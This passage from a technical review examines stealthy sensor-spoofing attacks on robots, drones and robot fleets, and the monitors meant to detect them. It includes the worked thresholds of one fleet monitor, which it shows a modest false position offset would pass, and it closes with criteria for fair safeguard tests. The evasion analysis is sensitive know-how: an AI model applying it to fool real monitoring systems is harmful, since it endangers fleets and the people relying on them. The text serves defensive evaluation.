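These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that does not meet them may still be vulnerable. The proofs show that suitable false images exist, but not how an attacker would compute them. Khazraei and colleagues expect systems that are stable without control to be better protected, but leave the formal analysis to future work.

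### What the attacker has to know

Khazraei and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system's dynamics and architecture in full, though not the statistics of its noise. The attacker does not need to know the current state of a linear system, but with a nonlinear one, an attacker without an accurate estimate of the state must choose between causing more damage and staying hidden. Keeping a robot's live data secret can therefore limit an attack even if the robot's design is public.

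Keeping the design secret seems to offer weaker protection. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) cites experiments on power-system control software in which attacks planned with limited knowledge of the model also went undetected.

Some guarantees depend on an assumption about what the attacker knows. Yan and colleagues bound the risk that a drone is inside a no-fly zone, assuming that the bias the attacker adds does not depend on the current noise or on earlier readings from the vulnerable sensor. An attacker who can read that sensor's data before altering it may violate this assumption.

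A patient attacker also gets many attempts. If a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of underestimating the risk at each step, in the worst case these chances add up to 100 per cent over 100 steps, or 20 seconds at five assessments a second, and there is no guarantee for the period as a whole. The designer can choose a smaller chance for each step, but the monitor then has to report higher risks.

### What the attacker can physically achieve

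The undetectability results for cameras assume deep access to the robot. Khazraei and colleagues assume an attacker who alters images in the camera's software or on the connection to the controller, and who may also have to falsify other sensors' readings to match. They note that physical spoofing may not be able to produce the images their attack requires. Someone with a printed pattern or a projector can produce far fewer image sequences, so a monitor that fails against an attacker with software access may still work against a physical attack. In physical tests of VOGUES, for example, the projector was too weak to evade the monitor.

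Authentication verifies that data come from the right sensor and that nobody has changed them on the way. This helps against an attacker on the connection, but not against a misleading object in front of the camera. Al-Eryani makes this point about mobile phones that correctly report a radio condition the attacker has created. Likewise, a camera with a perfectly secure connection would deliver an accurate image of an adversarial pattern.

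### Whether a trusted sensor is out of reach

A sensor that the attacker cannot influence limits how long an undetected error can build up. Suppose a monitor accepts a false drift of 2 centimetres per step, with five steps a second. After a minute, the estimate could be 6 metres off. If a trusted sensor supplies a position once a second and the filter resets to that position each time, the error is at most 10 centimetres plus the trusted sensor's own error. The trusted sensor can therefore be slow and even fairly noisy and still prevent most of the harm.

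Without such a sensor, the monitor depends entirely on data that the attacker may control. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor that checks agents using only their own messages and a model of their behaviour cannot, in the worst case, tolerate even one corrupted channel, however accurately it detects accidental faults.

### Influence and detectability in a robot fleet

An attacker who wants to remain undetected usually has to accept less influence. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, August 2026) models this trade-off for a fleet that picks up and delivers passengers. A central server assigns requests according to the positions the robots report. Compromised robots report false positions, attract requests and then fail to serve them.

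The model limits how far a reported position can be from the true one. A larger limit gives the attackers more requests to interfere with, but it also lowers their trust scores. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between a robot's reported position and a trusted reference, divided by the diameter of the road network. The expected trust score is

$$\mu = \mu_a + (\mu_c - \mu_a)(1-\Delta)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average score of honest robots and $\mu_a$ the average under the stealthiest type of attack in the calibration data. Francos and colleagues calibrated the scores on real GPS recordings from aerial and ground vehicles, with and without spoofing. The monitor averages each robot's score over 67 one-minute steps and removes the robot from the fleet if the average is below 0.673.

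With these settings, the position check can miss large position errors. Honest robots have an average score of 0.763. If $\mu_c$ has the same value, a robot whose reported position is off by 10 per cent of the network's diameter has an expected score of at least 0.9 × 0.763 = 0.687, even if $\mu_a$ is zero. This is above the removal threshold, so the check would remove such a robot only if random variation pushed its average below the threshold.

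A second check therefore scores each robot's behaviour, counting successful pickups in its favour and expired requests and disruptive reassignments against it. With the published settings, this check can remove a robot with no pickups only after at least 32 penalties, and each pickup offsets nine more. The simulated attackers never serve the requests assigned to them, so their penalties accumulate. Attackers that serve some of their requests would be harder to catch, and Francos and colleagues leave them to future research.

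The simulations covered two days with 35 honest robots and demand data from San Francisco taxis, and results were usually averaged over 100 samples of demand. Without a monitor, when the distance limit was large, a single attacker was enough to make the backlog and cancellations grow persistently. Tighter limits made the attackers' trust scores more like those of honest robots, but the fleet's performance still deteriorated.

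The position check identified some attackers sooner, and the behaviour check later found others whose positions looked plausible. Together, the two checks left the fewest attackers in the fleet and removed few honest robots.

These simulations assume the link between distance and detectability, because the formula generates the trust scores. The new finding is that small false displacements are enough to disrupt the fleet. The disruption also depends on spare capacity. The fleet had little to make up for lost service, because 35 robots was the smallest fleet that the researchers considered stable without an attack.

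Removing the attackers did not always restore the service. A planner that simulated ten minutes ahead could remain unstable because of the earlier backlog and cancellations. With 49 honest robots, one attacker and a 30-minute planning horizon, the planner recovered and did better than a simpler assignment rule.

The attackers knew the routing method, the open requests and the other robots' positions, but not the monitor's thresholds or its current trust scores, so they were less adaptive than the attacker in Urbina and colleagues' work. The defenders also had an advantage, because the simulation used each robot's true position as the trusted reference. A real fleet would need an independent source for that reference.

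### When researchers re-tested published detectors

Past research on adversarial examples gives reason to distrust tests with attackers who don't know the safeguard. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten published detectors and defeated all of them with attacks designed for each one. The detectors relied on differences between adversarial and normal images, but many of these differences came from particular attacks, and an informed attacker could avoid them.

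Researchers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences tested this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and circumvented all of them. The attacks in the original evaluations had been too weak or poorly matched to the defence.

Both studies concern image classifiers rather than robots that track objects over time. A robot's motion and its other sensors can restrict an attacker in ways that a single image does not. But the teams that built PercepGuard and VOGUES also produced the results on how these monitors perform against informed attackers, and Tramèr and colleagues show why such results need independent confirmation. The *FlyTrap* tests of 2025, in which PercepGuard rarely raised an alarm, provide some outside evidence.

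### What a fair test has to report

The following criteria make it possible to compare safeguards against informed attackers.

| Criterion | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Access to the model, test, threshold and live data, and whether the attack targets this safeguard | Detecting an uninformed attack puts no limit on what an informed one can do |
| Harm at a fixed false-alarm rate | The largest deviation without an alarm, and the average time between false alarms | Almost any monitor can reduce harm by raising more alarms |
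| Detection delay | The time from the start of the attack to the alarm, and the deviation by then | The response has to begin from that deviation |
| Setting | Recorded, simulated or physical, and which sensors the attacker can change | Some digital attacks are impossible to carry out physically |
| Number of scenes | How many independent scenes the test used, and how the researchers chose them | Twenty scenes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 14 per cent |
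| Unprotected baseline | The worst harm the same attacker can cause with the safeguard switched off | The filter or the scene may already limit the harm |

The attacker should optimise the attack again for the baseline, which has no monitor. An attack designed to evade a monitor is usually weaker than one that doesn't have to, so using the same attack in both tests would make the monitor look less useful than it is.

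A single experiment may not meet all of these criteria. Urbina and colleagues point out that data from normal operation give the most reliable false-alarm rates but little opportunity to test attacks. Simulations allow any attack, but their false alarms are less realistic. A physical testbed falls between the two, because researchers can attack it only as far as the equipment and people nearby remain safe.
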